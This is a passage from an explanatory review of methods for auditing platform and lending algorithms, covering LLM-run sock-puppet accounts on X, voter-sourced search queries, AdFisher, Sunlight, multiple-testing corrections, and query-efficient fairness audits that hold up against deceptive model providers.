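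Finally, bots can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments in which just under 9,000 people chose videos on a site that imitated YouTube while the researchers controlled the recommendations. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes in the short term. The experiments couldn't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

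### Changing the profile but not the behaviour

Copied histories give an account realistic tastes, but they don't show how a platform would treat the same person with a different age or gender. Comparing real users doesn't help much either, because 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds also click on different things. Researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University separated the effects of age and clicking behaviour in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, published in July 2026. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

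The language model GPT-4o operated the accounts according to 14 personas. Each persona combined demographic details drawn from US census data with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. For each persona there were 80 accounts, which the researchers randomly divided into four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. The others each had one detail changed:

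- the age, through the date of birth given to X;
- the gender, through the display name;
- the location, through the internet address.

The persona's instructions were the same in all four groups, so an account could behave like a 65-year-old conservative woman while its profile listed her age as 25.

The researchers define their estimand, the quantity that the audit sets out to measure, as the change in expected content when the signal changes and the behaviour rule does not. With u for the profile that X sees and π for the behaviour rule, it is

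Δ_π(u₁, u₀) = E[Y | u₁, π] − E[Y | u₀, π].

Y is a measure of the content, such as the share of toxic tweets, and E is its average over all the trajectories that could result. An audit that gives its younger and older accounts different scripts estimates something else:

E[Y | u₁, π₁] − E[Y | u₀, π₀].

Any difference it finds could come from the profile, the script or both.

The actions can still vary under a fixed rule, so the estimand includes any feedback loop that the profile starts. It is the total effect of a stated age, which could be much larger than the direct weight that X's algorithm gives to age.

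The design also does not show how the feeds of young and old users differ in practice, because it deliberately removes the differences caused by how each group typically behaves.

### What the accounts saw on X

Each account had four sessions a day on the For You feed, which X's algorithm selects, and four on the Following feed, which shows tweets from followed accounts, newest first. The comparison between the feeds covers all the accounts, whatever their profiles. The For You percentages are relative changes, and an asterisk marks those the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

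| Content | Share of Following feed | Change in For You | For left-leaning personas | For right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

Toxic tweets had the largest relative increase, from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed, but political tweets rose more in absolute terms, by about 5.4 percentage points compared with 1.5. Right-leaning tweets became more common for both kinds of persona, which suggests a general tilt to the right rather than an attempt to match each account's views.

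Before the experiment, GPT-4o chose which accounts each persona would follow from X's list of suggestions. Those choices determined what appeared in the Following feed, which was the baseline. If left-leaning personas followed mostly polite accounts, even a small amount of toxic content in the For You feed would count as a large increase. The For You feed also includes tweets from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking the same tweets differently.

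Changing the profiles made little difference on average. The researchers tested the effect of three profile changes on six measures of content. Two of the 18 results were significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.9 expected by chance. Older profiles got slightly more toxic content from the algorithm (0.8 points), and more urban ones got less polarising content (1.6 points). Neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

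An average can hide effects that point in opposite directions. If an older profile raises the share of left-leaning tweets by two points for one persona and lowers it by two for another, the average effect is zero. The researchers therefore estimated the effects for each persona separately. Of these 252 estimates (14 personas, three changes and six measures), 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. For each of the six measures, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero.

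This is fair evidence that profiles matter for some personas, but it doesn't show which ones. Half of the 26 could be due to chance, and each is based on comparing groups of 20 accounts. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They could check the joint tests by shuffling the profile labels within each persona, as an auditor can do with stated ages in a scripted audit.

The null results are also hard to interpret, because X may not have detected every signal. It received the date of birth directly but had to infer gender from the display name. If it never inferred gender, the audit would find no gender effect even if X treats men and women differently when it can tell them apart. Location poses a similar problem, because a browser can reveal where a computer really is. Pecher and colleagues tested their set-up for such leaks before their TikTok audit.

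### Whether the model's biases cancel out

GPT-4o may not react to tweets as people do. For example, it might like fewer angry posts than a real person with the same politics. The MIT and Carnegie Mellon paper says in its review of earlier work that such biases cancel out because the audit compares accounts with the same persona. Its discussion section limits this claim to additive biases.

That limit is important. Let b(u) be the amount by which the model's behaviour changes the content that an account with profile u receives, compared with what a real person would receive. Then

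Δ_model = Δ_person + b(u₁) − b(u₀).

The bias cancels only if b is the same for both profiles. Suppose real people with some persona would get 20% toxic tweets with a younger profile and 30% with an older one. If GPT-4o's milder reactions reduce both figures by 5 points, the accounts get 15% and 25%, and the difference is still 10 points. But suppose X sends older profiles more toxic tweets only after they like a few, and GPT-4o never likes any. Both accounts might then get 15%. The audit would show no effect of age, although real people would experience one.

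The second case is quite plausible, since a feed chooses what to show based on the account's past activity. Random assignment still makes the result a valid causal estimate for accounts that behave like GPT-4o playing a persona, but the estimate may not hold for people who fit the persona. The researchers argue that the model doesn't have to imitate people closely, as long as its rule is fixed and its behaviour is realistic enough to trigger personalisation. That is enough to detect that X responds to a profile. Estimating how strongly it responds for real users would require better evidence of how they behave, such as comparing the model's likes with those of real people shown the same tweets.

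Bias also affects the comparison between feeds, as the paper acknowledges. If GPT-4o likes too many political tweets, X will put more of them in the For You feed, and the design does not subtract that effect.

### Queries collected from voters

An auditor of a search engine can take the wording of queries from users, so that the queries reflect what people want to know, and then use the same list for every account and place. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine (2020) argued for this in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections*, because most earlier audits had used queries chosen by researchers, often just the names of candidates.

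Before the 2018 US congressional elections, researchers asked people recruited online what they had searched for or would search for. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 2,526 search phrases from 392 eligible voters. 84% of the phrases appeared only once, and only 391 explicitly mentioned a candidate. Half of those 391 also included something specific, such as the candidate's position on healthcare. Other phrases were about where to vote or who was on the ballot. The researchers judged 31% of the distinct phrases to be biased, broadly defined as expressing a preference for or against something, and 69% of the voters had supplied at least one biased phrase.

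They then compared the voters' phrases with 495 partisan phrases that another team had taken from politicians' speeches for a large audit of Google. Only seven matched, including "gun control" and "early voting". The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it counted only exact matches and the other team had also searched for Google's suggested completions of its phrases, which reflect what people search for. Still, politicians' speeches look like a poor guide to voters' searches.

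The survey's respondents may not search for what they said they would. About 79% said they were likely to run the searches they listed, but that is also self-reported. Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Searching for Representation*, came closer to real behaviour by asking 150 people to imagine a problem with a Social Security payment, use Google to find the name of their representative in Congress, and record every query they tried.

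Lurie and Mulligan turned the answers into templates, such as a place name followed by "congressional representative", and filled in the names of towns, counties and postcodes across California. They considered browser extensions too invasive and expensive, and Google's public data on popular searches leaves out queries this rare. They collected 1,803 pages of results in each of two rounds about a week apart. About 12% had a top result likely to mislead, for example by naming one representative for a county that has several. The top result changed for 30% of the queries between rounds, but the share of misleading top results stayed the same.

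Freezing a list of queries leaves out the searches people make after seeing the first results. This may not have mattered much for Lurie and Mulligan, whose 150 participants recorded 166 queries, about 1.1 each. But the participants were doing a short paid task, and someone with a real problem might have kept searching.

In *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results*, Perreault, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a frozen list on a much larger scale during the 2022 US midterm elections. Of its 161 queries, 74 came from Google's data on popular searches. The researchers picked most of the rest by hand from the 2018 voter survey to fill gaps, so voters supplied much of the wording but didn't decide the balance of topics. An automated browser ran the list from hundreds of places over 30 days. After removing places with location errors, the researchers had 3.45 million pages of results from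 786 places.

The study found that in 71% of the cases where Google showed people a state, county or local government website, it belonged to a government that didn't serve them. A county site in North Carolina, for example, turned up mostly in other states. The effect on voters was probably smaller than you would expect from that figure, because when a page contained both right and wrong government websites, a right one came first 84% of the time.

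The fixed list let Perreault and colleagues compare 786 places, but it also affected what they found. They excluded popular searches that named a state or town so that the same queries would work everywhere. A voter who gets the wrong county's website can search again with their own county's name, but the audit doesn't include that second search. Templates like Lurie and Mulligan's can add place names while keeping the list fixed. An auditor could also set a follow-up rule in advance, such as repeating the search with the county's name whenever the first page shows the wrong county's website.

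### A question from families in Kyrgyzstan

In *Empire Amplifier*, users supplied the research question. Some of the researchers had spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan. Parents there worried that YouTube was making their children prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. But the children might have liked those videos best, so watching families couldn't show whether YouTube was steering the children toward Russian. The researchers worked out the audit's questions in conversation with the families and with Kyrgyz research assistants.

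The researchers took 144 popular search terms from Google's data, 59 of them related to children's interests, and confirmed 35 of those 59 against what they had seen in the families. They didn't rely on the families' own searches alone because the families, recruited through personal contacts, might not be typical. They ran every term in its original form, in Kyrgyz and in Russian. Even with equal numbers of Kyrgyz and Russian searches, children's terms returned more Russian videos than adults' terms did. Words spelt the same in both languages, such as the name of the game Minecraft, also returned mostly Russian results.

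The researchers studied recommendations by combining fixed inputs with responsive ones. Each account first watched ten videos from a list for its persona, which was a child or an adult watching in Kyrgyz or Russian. It then took eight random steps, each time opening a recommended video or returning to the homepage. Recommendations stayed mostly Russian for the Russian child accounts and mostly Kyrgyz for the Kyrgyz adult accounts. The Kyrgyz child accounts started with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but by the eighth step, videos in English and videos without words had each become more common than Kyrgyz ones.

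For these children, YouTube's recommendations shifted away from Kyrgyz, as the parents had feared, but not mainly towards Russian. The random clicking may have contributed, because each English cartoon an account happened to open could lead YouTube to recommend more of them. A child who wanted Kyrgyz videos would have chosen differently, so a second set of accounts that picked a Kyrgyz video whenever one appeared would show whether the shift depends on random clicking.

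The families also wanted to know what they could do about it. One family had blocked popular Russian video bloggers, and its children then watched almost entirely in English. The researchers tested whether sharing a device would help. They used accounts that watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, paused for five minutes and then watched ten videos for children. These accounts got more Kyrgyz recommendations than those of children with their own device, even when the children's videos were in Russian.

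Interviews can serve a similar purpose. According to *AutoLike*, Nigatu and colleagues combined them with sock puppets to study how YouTube in Ethiopia recommends sexual content to people searching for harmless things such as television shows.

A question that comes from one community may not suit another. The researchers repeated the Kyrgyz audit in Algeria, expecting French, the former colonial language, to play the role that Russian plays in Kyrgyzstan. Instead, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. The researchers couldn't interpret this result because they didn't know what Algerian families were worried about.

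## Finding unexpected harms and then testing them

Auditors who favour generating inputs step by step say that a fixed plan misses any harm its author didn't foresee. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026), for example, argues that simulated tests of personalised AI tools miss harms that arise from how people use those tools. Defenders of fixed plans answer that anyone who looks through enough output will find something that resembles a harm. Both can be right, because exploring freely may turn up more real harms and also more false ones.

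A single recording is enough to prove that a harm can occur, so false findings are mostly a risk with claims about patterns. For example, if an audit finds that younger accounts receive more gambling promotions than older ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Evidence that exploration finds more

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. Everyday audits, such as the audit of Twitter's image cropping, show that users can find problems a company's testers missed. But the best-known cases became known because they succeeded, and nobody counts the suspicions that were not confirmed.

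*WeAudit* (2025) provides a little more than anecdotal evidence. People used its tool to audit image generators and reported biases and harms that had previously escaped detection. Of their 164 reports, 74% compared the outputs of different prompts. Comparing outputs may well help people notice harms, but the high share isn't surprising because the tool had a feature for making these comparisons.

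Auditors can also use a language model to help them look for unexpected harms. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) had industry practitioners audit two commercial services: OpenAI's GPT-3, tested on question answering, and a Microsoft Azure service that classifies text as positive or negative. Their tool, AdaTest++, lets the auditor ask a language model for test sentences, such as positive statements about immigration. The auditor runs these on the service and marks each result as a pass, a fail or "not sure". A tree of topics shows where the failures are concentrated, which helps the auditor decide what to test next.

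While designing the tool, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers use a prototype to test a sentiment classifier. One researcher began with clearly positive and clearly negative sentences, found no failures, and moved on to slightly positive ones. Someone writing a fixed list could have included both kinds, but wouldn't have known which should make up most of the tests.

The practitioners found failures on 26 topics across the two services, including some that earlier work had under-reported. This shows that the method works on commercial systems, at least as they were in 2023. The researchers studied how people worked with the tool and didn't compare it with a fixed list, so the study doesn't show whether such a list would have found fewer failures.

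*LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that AdaTest, the tool that Rastogi and colleagues extended, made users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs. But this figure doesn't show whether responsive tests beat fixed ones. To test that, researchers could give two teams the same number of queries, let only one team see results along the way, and then check both teams' findings on new queries.

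As with steering a feed, following failures this way doesn't show how common they are, because AdaTest suggests new tests that resemble earlier ones.

### Why the same data can't confirm a suspicion

Suppose an auditor reads the saved feeds of several accounts aged 15 and 30 and notices that the younger accounts got more gambling promotions. A significance test on those feeds would calculate how often chance produces such a large gap in gambling promotions. But the auditor chose gambling because the gap was large, and would have tested videos about loneliness if the gap had been there instead. Chance produces a gap that large in at least one topic much more often than in gambling promotions specifically, so the test understates how easily chance could explain the finding.

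With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%, as calculated earlier. On average there will be one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each comparison must then reach 0.25%, and the overall risk falls back to

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^20 ≈ 4.9%.

The stricter threshold requires more accounts. In the test that splits accounts into groups in every possible way, four accounts of each age are enough to reach 5%, because they can be split in 35 ways. Reaching 0.25% requires at least 400 splits, so the test needs six accounts of each age, which give 462.

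A more serious problem is that the auditor may not know how many comparisons to correct for. Someone who scrolls through saved feeds may consider hundreds of possible patterns without writing any of them down.

The alternative is to explore one set of accounts, choose a single hypothesis, and test it on fresh accounts at the ordinary 5% level. The auditor can consider any number of patterns in the first set, because the fresh accounts are used for only one test. If that test fails and the auditor tests the next most promising pattern on the same fresh accounts, the correction is needed again because there are now two tests.

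Fresh accounts also give a better estimate of how large an effect is. If chance typically moves each gap by about 5 points in either direction (one standard deviation), the highest of 20 gaps will average about 9 points even when the platform treats everyone alike. A gap that the auditor picked out for its size will therefore tend to shrink when measured again.

Testing an unexpected harm requires new accounts, not just new videos from the same accounts. If a chance event early on filled one feed with gambling promotions, the second half of that feed will probably contain them too.

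### AdFisher

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built this separation into a program called AdFisher. They used it to study Google's Ad Settings page, which showed people what Google had inferred about them and let them change it. Their experiment on gender and job advertisements went as follows:

1. Ten automated browsers with no history start at the same time on one machine. The program randomly assigns five to each group.
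2. One group sets its gender to female on the Ad Settings page and the other to male. All ten then visit the same 100 employment websites.
3. All ten collect the advertisements that Google shows on a news site, the *Times of India*. The program repeats these steps until it has 100 blocks of ten browsers.
4. Using 900 of the browsers, the program trains a classifier to guess a browser's group from the titles and web addresses of its advertisements.
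5. The classifier guesses the groups of the other 100 browsers. If Google ignored gender, it should be right about half the time.
6. The program shuffles the group labels within each block a million times and checks how often the classifier does as well by chance.

The classifier explores the first 900 browsers for patterns. It can try a huge number of them without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the researcher tests only the pattern it settles on, using the last 100 browsers. Datta and colleagues explain that a researcher could instead guess what might differ and, for example, count advertisements that contain the word "alcohol" after visits to websites about substance abuse. But good guesses take effort, and they don't help find unexpected differences.

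In May 2014 the classifier was right 93% of the time, and the result remained highly significant after correction for all five gender experiments (p < 0.00005). The advertisements that best identified the male group were for a coaching service that promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Datta and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible.

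They repeated the experiment in July and also tried two variations, one of them on the *Guardian*'s website. There was no significant difference in any of the three, and the classifier was right only 55% to 57% of the time. In the direct repeat, the coaching advertisements appeared 48 times, compared with 2,170 in May. All 48 went to the male group, and the advertisement was the classifier's second-strongest indicator of a male browser, but there were too few appearances for a statistically significant result. The July runs therefore don't confirm the May result, but they are only weak evidence against it.

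Another finding held up better. Browsers that had visited 100 websites about substance abuse received 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, 16% of their total. The control group received none, and the Ad Settings page listed no interests for either group. Three further runs in July, including one on the *Guardian*'s website, also found significant differences. The centre's website was among the 100, so the centre may simply have been paying to reach people who had already visited it.

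Datta and colleagues ran 21 experiments with 17,370 automated browsers. Each experiment compared two groups, so testing 300 possible causes would have taken 300 experiments, and testing combinations of them many more.

### Sunlight

In *Sunlight* (2015), Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues tested hundreds of possible causes at once by giving each account a random mixture of them. They wrote more than 300 emails on topics such as cars, religion and illness, and gave each of 119 Gmail accounts a 20% chance of receiving each email. Each email therefore reached about 24 accounts, and the other 95 or so served as its controls. Because the emails were assigned at random, the same 119 accounts could be used to test every email.

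The software divides the accounts into a training set and a testing set. In the training set, it looks for the few emails that best predict which accounts receive a particular advertisement. This produces hypotheses such as "this advertisement goes to accounts with the email about dieting or the one about yoga". The software tests each hypothesis on the testing set and then corrects for the number of hypotheses. Suppose N testing accounts received the advertisement, and B of them had at least one of the k emails in the hypothesis. The p-value before correction is

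p = Σ_{i=B}^{N} C(N, i) · a^i · (1 − a)^(N−i), with a = 1 − 0.8^k.

Here, *a* is the chance that an account has at least one of the *k* emails. If ten testing accounts received the advertisement and all ten had the dieting email, then *p* = 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million.

This example also shows a drawback of setting data aside. If only ten accounts received the advertisement, about three of them would be in the testing set. Even if all three had the dieting email, p would be 0.2^3 = 0.8%, which isn't nearly low enough when there are hundreds of other hypotheses to correct for.

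Over 33 days, Lecuyer and colleagues collected 19,543 different advertisements and classified 2,890 of them (15%) as targeted. Some of the targeted ones were aimed at emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money trouble, although a Google help page said Gmail didn't use such information to target advertising. As with AdFisher, the researchers couldn't tell who was responsible or whether the targeting was deliberate.

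In tests on recommendations from Amazon and YouTube, which tell users why they are seeing an item, Sunlight's careful confirmation removed false findings but also lost some real ones. Every link it reported was correct, but it found only 46% of the real links on Amazon and 52% on YouTube. XRay, an earlier system from the same team that had no significance tests, found 78% of the real links on Amazon and 68% on YouTube, but 19% of the links it reported on Amazon and 7% on YouTube were wrong.

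### When more hypotheses mean fewer findings

Testing every pattern that looks at all promising can leave an audit with fewer findings. Lecuyer and colleagues compared two ways of generating hypotheses from one day of Gmail data. A permissive method proposed 3,282 hypotheses, of which 836 were significant at the 5% level before correction. A more selective method proposed 928, of which 486 were significant. But after a strict correction for multiple testing, the selective method had 80% more findings left, because the permissive method's many weak hypotheses had made the significance threshold stricter for its good ones.

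The number of significant findings also depends on the correction used. The strict Holm-Bonferroni correction limits the risk of even a single false finding to 5%. The milder Benjamini-Yekutieli correction allows about 5% of the reported findings to be false on average. In a larger study of advertising on websites, 75% of hypotheses were significant before correction, 46% after the milder correction and 21% after the strict one. The milder correction suits an auditor who wants leads to investigate, but an auditor who plans to accuse a company of one specific violation should use the strict one.

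Lecuyer and colleagues also criticise AdFisher for testing all the advertisements together. Its test shows that the male and female groups received different advertisements, but not which advertisements accounted for the difference. The AdFisher researchers identified the coaching service by inspecting the classifier. This limitation hardly matters when the counts are 1,852 and 318, but it could if they were closer.

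Sunlight also has a weakness, because its test assumes that the advertisements one account receives don't affect what other accounts receive. Datta and colleagues reject that assumption because all the accounts draw on the same advertisers' budgets, and once a budget runs out, nobody sees the advertisement. AdFisher's shuffling test doesn't need the assumption. Lecuyer and colleagues kept it because tests that avoid it are slower and miss more real effects. They advise investigators to follow up any result with another study.

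### Fresh accounts on a changing platform

A follow-up study isn't always possible. Google shut down advertising in Gmail on 10 November 2014, while Lecuyer and colleagues were still collecting data, so nobody could test their Gmail findings on new accounts. Other platforms change too, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem by running all the accounts at once and leaving some unexamined until there is a hypothesis to test. These held-back accounts used the same platform in the same weeks, so they can show whether a pattern was real at the time. Accounts opened later show whether the pattern has lasted, but if it has disappeared, they can't show whether it was a fluke or the platform has changed, which is the difficulty with AdFisher's July runs.

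But held-back accounts help only if they included the behavior in the hypothesis. Suppose an exploring account lingers on videos about loneliness and starts receiving gambling promotions. If none of the held-back accounts lingered on such videos, the auditor can't use them to test the connection and has to open new ones. This is a particular problem for interactive designs, because their main advantage is reaching situations nobody planned for.

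In that case, the auditor should open the new accounts quickly. Some should repeat what the exploring account did, and others should skip the loneliness videos as controls. It also helps to rerun a comparison whose result is already known. If the result is the same, the platform probably hasn't changed much, so a failure to find the gambling promotions again is more informative. Lecuyer and colleagues planned to automate this step with a system that would run additional experiments to confirm plausible hypotheses.

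Later audits of advertising have used both real and invented profiles. *Beyond content analysis* (2019) looked for targeted advertisements by counting them across many real users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* used invented profiles, but it had only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it had none to hold back for testing.

Audits run by language models can use enough accounts to reserve some for testing. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, for example, had 20 accounts for each combination of persona and profile. The researchers could have looked for effects in ten accounts from each group and tested the five most promising on the other ten. Each of those five tests would have needed a p-value below 1%, whereas correcting for all 252 of the audit's estimates for individual personas requires one below 0.02%. However, halving the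 number of accounts makes the margin of error about 40% wider.

### Published code as a source of hypotheses

An auditor can also get hypotheses from a platform's code, if the company publishes any. X, formerly Twitter, released parts of its recommendation code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the code that assembles a user's timeline and worked backwards to find where each decision comes from.

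They found 13 dead ends, where the code depends on something that X hasn't released. For example, the code uses 30 weights to combine predictions of how a user will react to a post, such as by liking or replying to it. All 30 are set to zero in the release, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so the code shows which reactions X predicts but not how X weights them.

Bekavac and Mayer treat the mechanisms they found as hypotheses and suggest using sock puppets or internal data to check which ones are active. The table pairs three of the mechanisms with tests an auditor could try.

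| What the code shows | What it doesn't show | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking system drops posts more than 48 hours old | Whether X runs this version of the code | Look for a single older post among the ranked ones |
| The ranking model receives information on whether the author pays for a blue checkmark | Whether paying raises or lowers a post's score, and by how much | Publish matched posts from paying and non-paying accounts and compare their reach |
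| X's language model, Grok, can label posts as left, right or neutral, which a comment says is only for metrics | Whether X uses the resulting records for anything else | None from outside, because it requires X's internal records |

The 48-hour rule is the easiest to test, since one counterexample would disprove it. The auditor would have to leave out the video carousel, which comes from a part of the system that X hasn't released. The checkmark's effect is harder to test. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts are missing or inactive in the 2025 version, but the ranking model may have learned a similar boost. Comparing matched posts could reveal a difference in reach, but some of that difference could come from readers responding to the checkmark.

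Hypotheses drawn from a platform's code have a statistical advantage because the auditor didn't form them by looking at the platform's outputs. The auditor therefore doesn't need to hold back any accounts for testing, and can use existing recordings if they were made while the code was in use. An auditor who tests a dozen of these hypotheses must still correct for a dozen tests.

Code can also produce false leads. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings that the 2025 system no longer reaches, in files left over from 2023. One let posts by verified authors reach non-followers even when no one in the reader's network had given the usual sign of interest. The researchers say they would have reported mechanisms that X no longer runs if they hadn't checked which parts of the code were still connected.

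Even the connected parts may be out of date, because X published a rewritten version of its recommendation code in January 2026 that Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse. Some harms won't be visible in any code, because they come from what a ranking model has learned from its users. X's ranking models are missing from the 2025 release, so an outside auditor can study their effects only through the posts that X shows.

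## How many queries each approach needs

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score from 1 to 1,023 and approves everyone at or above a secret cutoff. The cutoff has 1,024 possible positions, including one that rejects everybody. An auditor who sees each answer before choosing the next query would start in the middle, with an applicant who scores 512. If the lender approves the applicant, the cutoff is 512 or lower; if not, it is higher. Either way, 512 positions remain. Each further query halves the number again, so the auditor finds the cutoff in ten queries (2^10 = 1,024).

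A list fixed in advance has to include all 1,023 scores to guarantee the same result. If it leaves out 700, for instance, the auditor can't tell a cutoff of 700 from a cutoff of 701. As a compromise, the auditor can send the scores in two batches. The first batch of 31 evenly spaced scores narrows the cutoff to 32 possible positions, and a second batch of 31 finds the right one. This takes 62 queries, and the auditor has to stop to look at the answers only once, between the batches.

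Halving works this well only under strong assumptions. Approval must switch from no to yes at a single score. If the lender also rejects everyone who scores exactly 613, ten queries will probably miss that rule. The answers must also be correct, because one wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If 5% of answers were wrong at random, the chance of at least one error in ten would be about 40%. Finally, the auditor must be able to submit any score, and the lender must not change the cutoff during the search.

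If all this holds, and the auditor knows how scores are distributed among men and women, the ten queries also reveal exactly how much their approval rates differ. Otherwise the auditor has to estimate the difference from a sample.

### What random sampling costs

Demographic parity is the requirement that a model approve two groups at the same rate. An auditor measures departures from it with the gap

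μ = P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0).

If a lender approves 60% of men and 48% of women, the gap in approval rates is 0.12. This measure does not account for whether the applicants would repay their loans.

The simplest audit draws n people at random from each group, queries the model on all of them and subtracts one approval rate from the other. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sampled rate p̂ is likely to be from the true rate p:

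P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

The gap will be within ε of the truth if both rates are within ε/2. To keep the overall risk of failure below δ, the auditor allows each rate a risk of δ/2:

2 · exp(−2n(ε/2)²) ≤ δ/2, which gives n ≥ 2 · ln(4/δ) / ε².

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to about 3,500 queries per group for an error of 0.05, and about 21,900 for an error of 0.02. These figures are conservative, and applying the inequality directly to the difference reduces them to about 1,480 and 9,220. The normal approximation that most statisticians would use gives about 770 and 4,800.

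Random sampling is the pre-specified design that interactive methods need to improve on. Halving its error takes four times as many queries, whichever formula the auditor uses, but the number of queries doesn't depend on how many possible applicants there are or how complicated the model is.

### Ruling out models one answer at a time

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends halving to more complicated models. The auditor can't see the company's model but knows which family it belongs to, such as linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and approve anyone above a threshold. The auditor also knows the make-up of the two groups, and so can calculate the gap for any model in the family.

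After each answer, the auditor rules out every model that would have answered differently. The remaining models are called the version space. Once the largest and smallest gaps among them differ by at most 2ε, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint, which can't be wrong by more than ε.

Suppose only four cutoffs are possible. From lowest to highest, they would produce gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.22, and the auditor wants to estimate the gap to within 0.02. One query that separates the lower two cutoffs from the upper two is enough. If the lower two remain, the auditor reports 0.035, which is off by 0.015 in either case. Finding the exact cutoff would take a second query.

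To choose the next query, the method looks ahead. Let V be the version space, and let V[x, y] be what remains of it if the company gives answer y to query x. The number of queries still needed is

Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps in V span at most 2ε, and otherwise 1 + min_x max_y Cost(V[x, y]).

The auditor assumes that each possible query will get the less helpful answer, then picks the query that would leave the least work in that case.

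Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic method can guarantee an accurate estimate with fewer queries than this. Their proof considers an opponent who makes up the answers as they go and always gives the less helpful one. Each query then reduces the number still needed by at most one. If the auditor stops too early, two models still fit every answer but have gaps more than 2ε apart. A deterministic method reports the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

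Randomized methods can need far fewer queries than deterministic ones if the auditor accepts a small risk of an inaccurate estimate. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the model rejects everyone in one group and might give any combination of answers to members of the other. A deterministic method needs to query about half of the second group to guarantee an error of at most 0.25, which means about half a million queries if that group has a million members. By Hoeffding's inequality, querying 24 of them at random would keep the error within 0.25 at least 90% of the time.

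Calculating the number of queries needed is also impractical for large families of models, even approximately. Yan and Zhang therefore offer a faster method. It guesses a model, looks for a small set of queries that would determine the gap if the guess were right, and sends them. The audit ends if every answer matches the guess. Otherwise, the method uses the mismatch to make a better guess.

How far an auditor can reduce the number of queries depends on the model family. For linear classifiers with d features, and groups whose features follow normal distributions, a separate halving search along each feature takes roughly d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 10 and the auditor wants an error of 0.02, that is far fewer queries than random sampling needs. This advantage can disappear for flexible families. Yan and Zhang measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number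 of people for whom a family's models can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is far above 1/ε² (2,500 for an error of 0.02), no method can do much better than random sampling on some populations and models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for audits that compare several groups.

### Companies that change the model or the answers

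Yan and Zhang show that even an accurate estimate from random sampling can easily become useless if the company changes its model after the audit. Suppose the company rejects everyone in one group, and its family of models can give any combination of answers to the 800 people in the other. The auditor queries 400 of the 800 at random, sees 200 approvals and correctly estimates a gap of about 0.50. The company then switches to a model that repeats those 400 answers and rejects the other 400 people. The gap falls to 0.25, but an auditor who repeated the original queries would get the same answers. If the new model approved the other 400 instead, the gap would rise to 0.75.

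An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the family that fits the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the estimate. Yan and Zhang's method has this property because it keeps querying until all the remaining models nearly agree on the gap. The guarantee assumes that the company will keep giving the same answers to the old queries, since the auditor could check them at any time.

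A company could also falsify answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many it would need to change. To hide the part of a gap that exceeds the permitted limit, it must change at least

m = (excess gap) × (number of queries in the smaller group).

With 400 queries split equally between two groups, the company can hide an excess of 0.01 by giving two false answers. With 3,500 queries per group it would need 35, which is still only one answer in 200. If the auditor already knows the correct answers to 20 of the queries and the company can't tell which ones, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^20, or about 10%.

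Companies react to queries they can see. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements. Meta ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found, according to the report.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of queries. The company answers all of them, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to read only some of the answers without revealing which. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. This protection sacrifices some of the efficiency of a small audit, because the company has to process the whole set even if the auditor reads only a few answers.

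### BAFA

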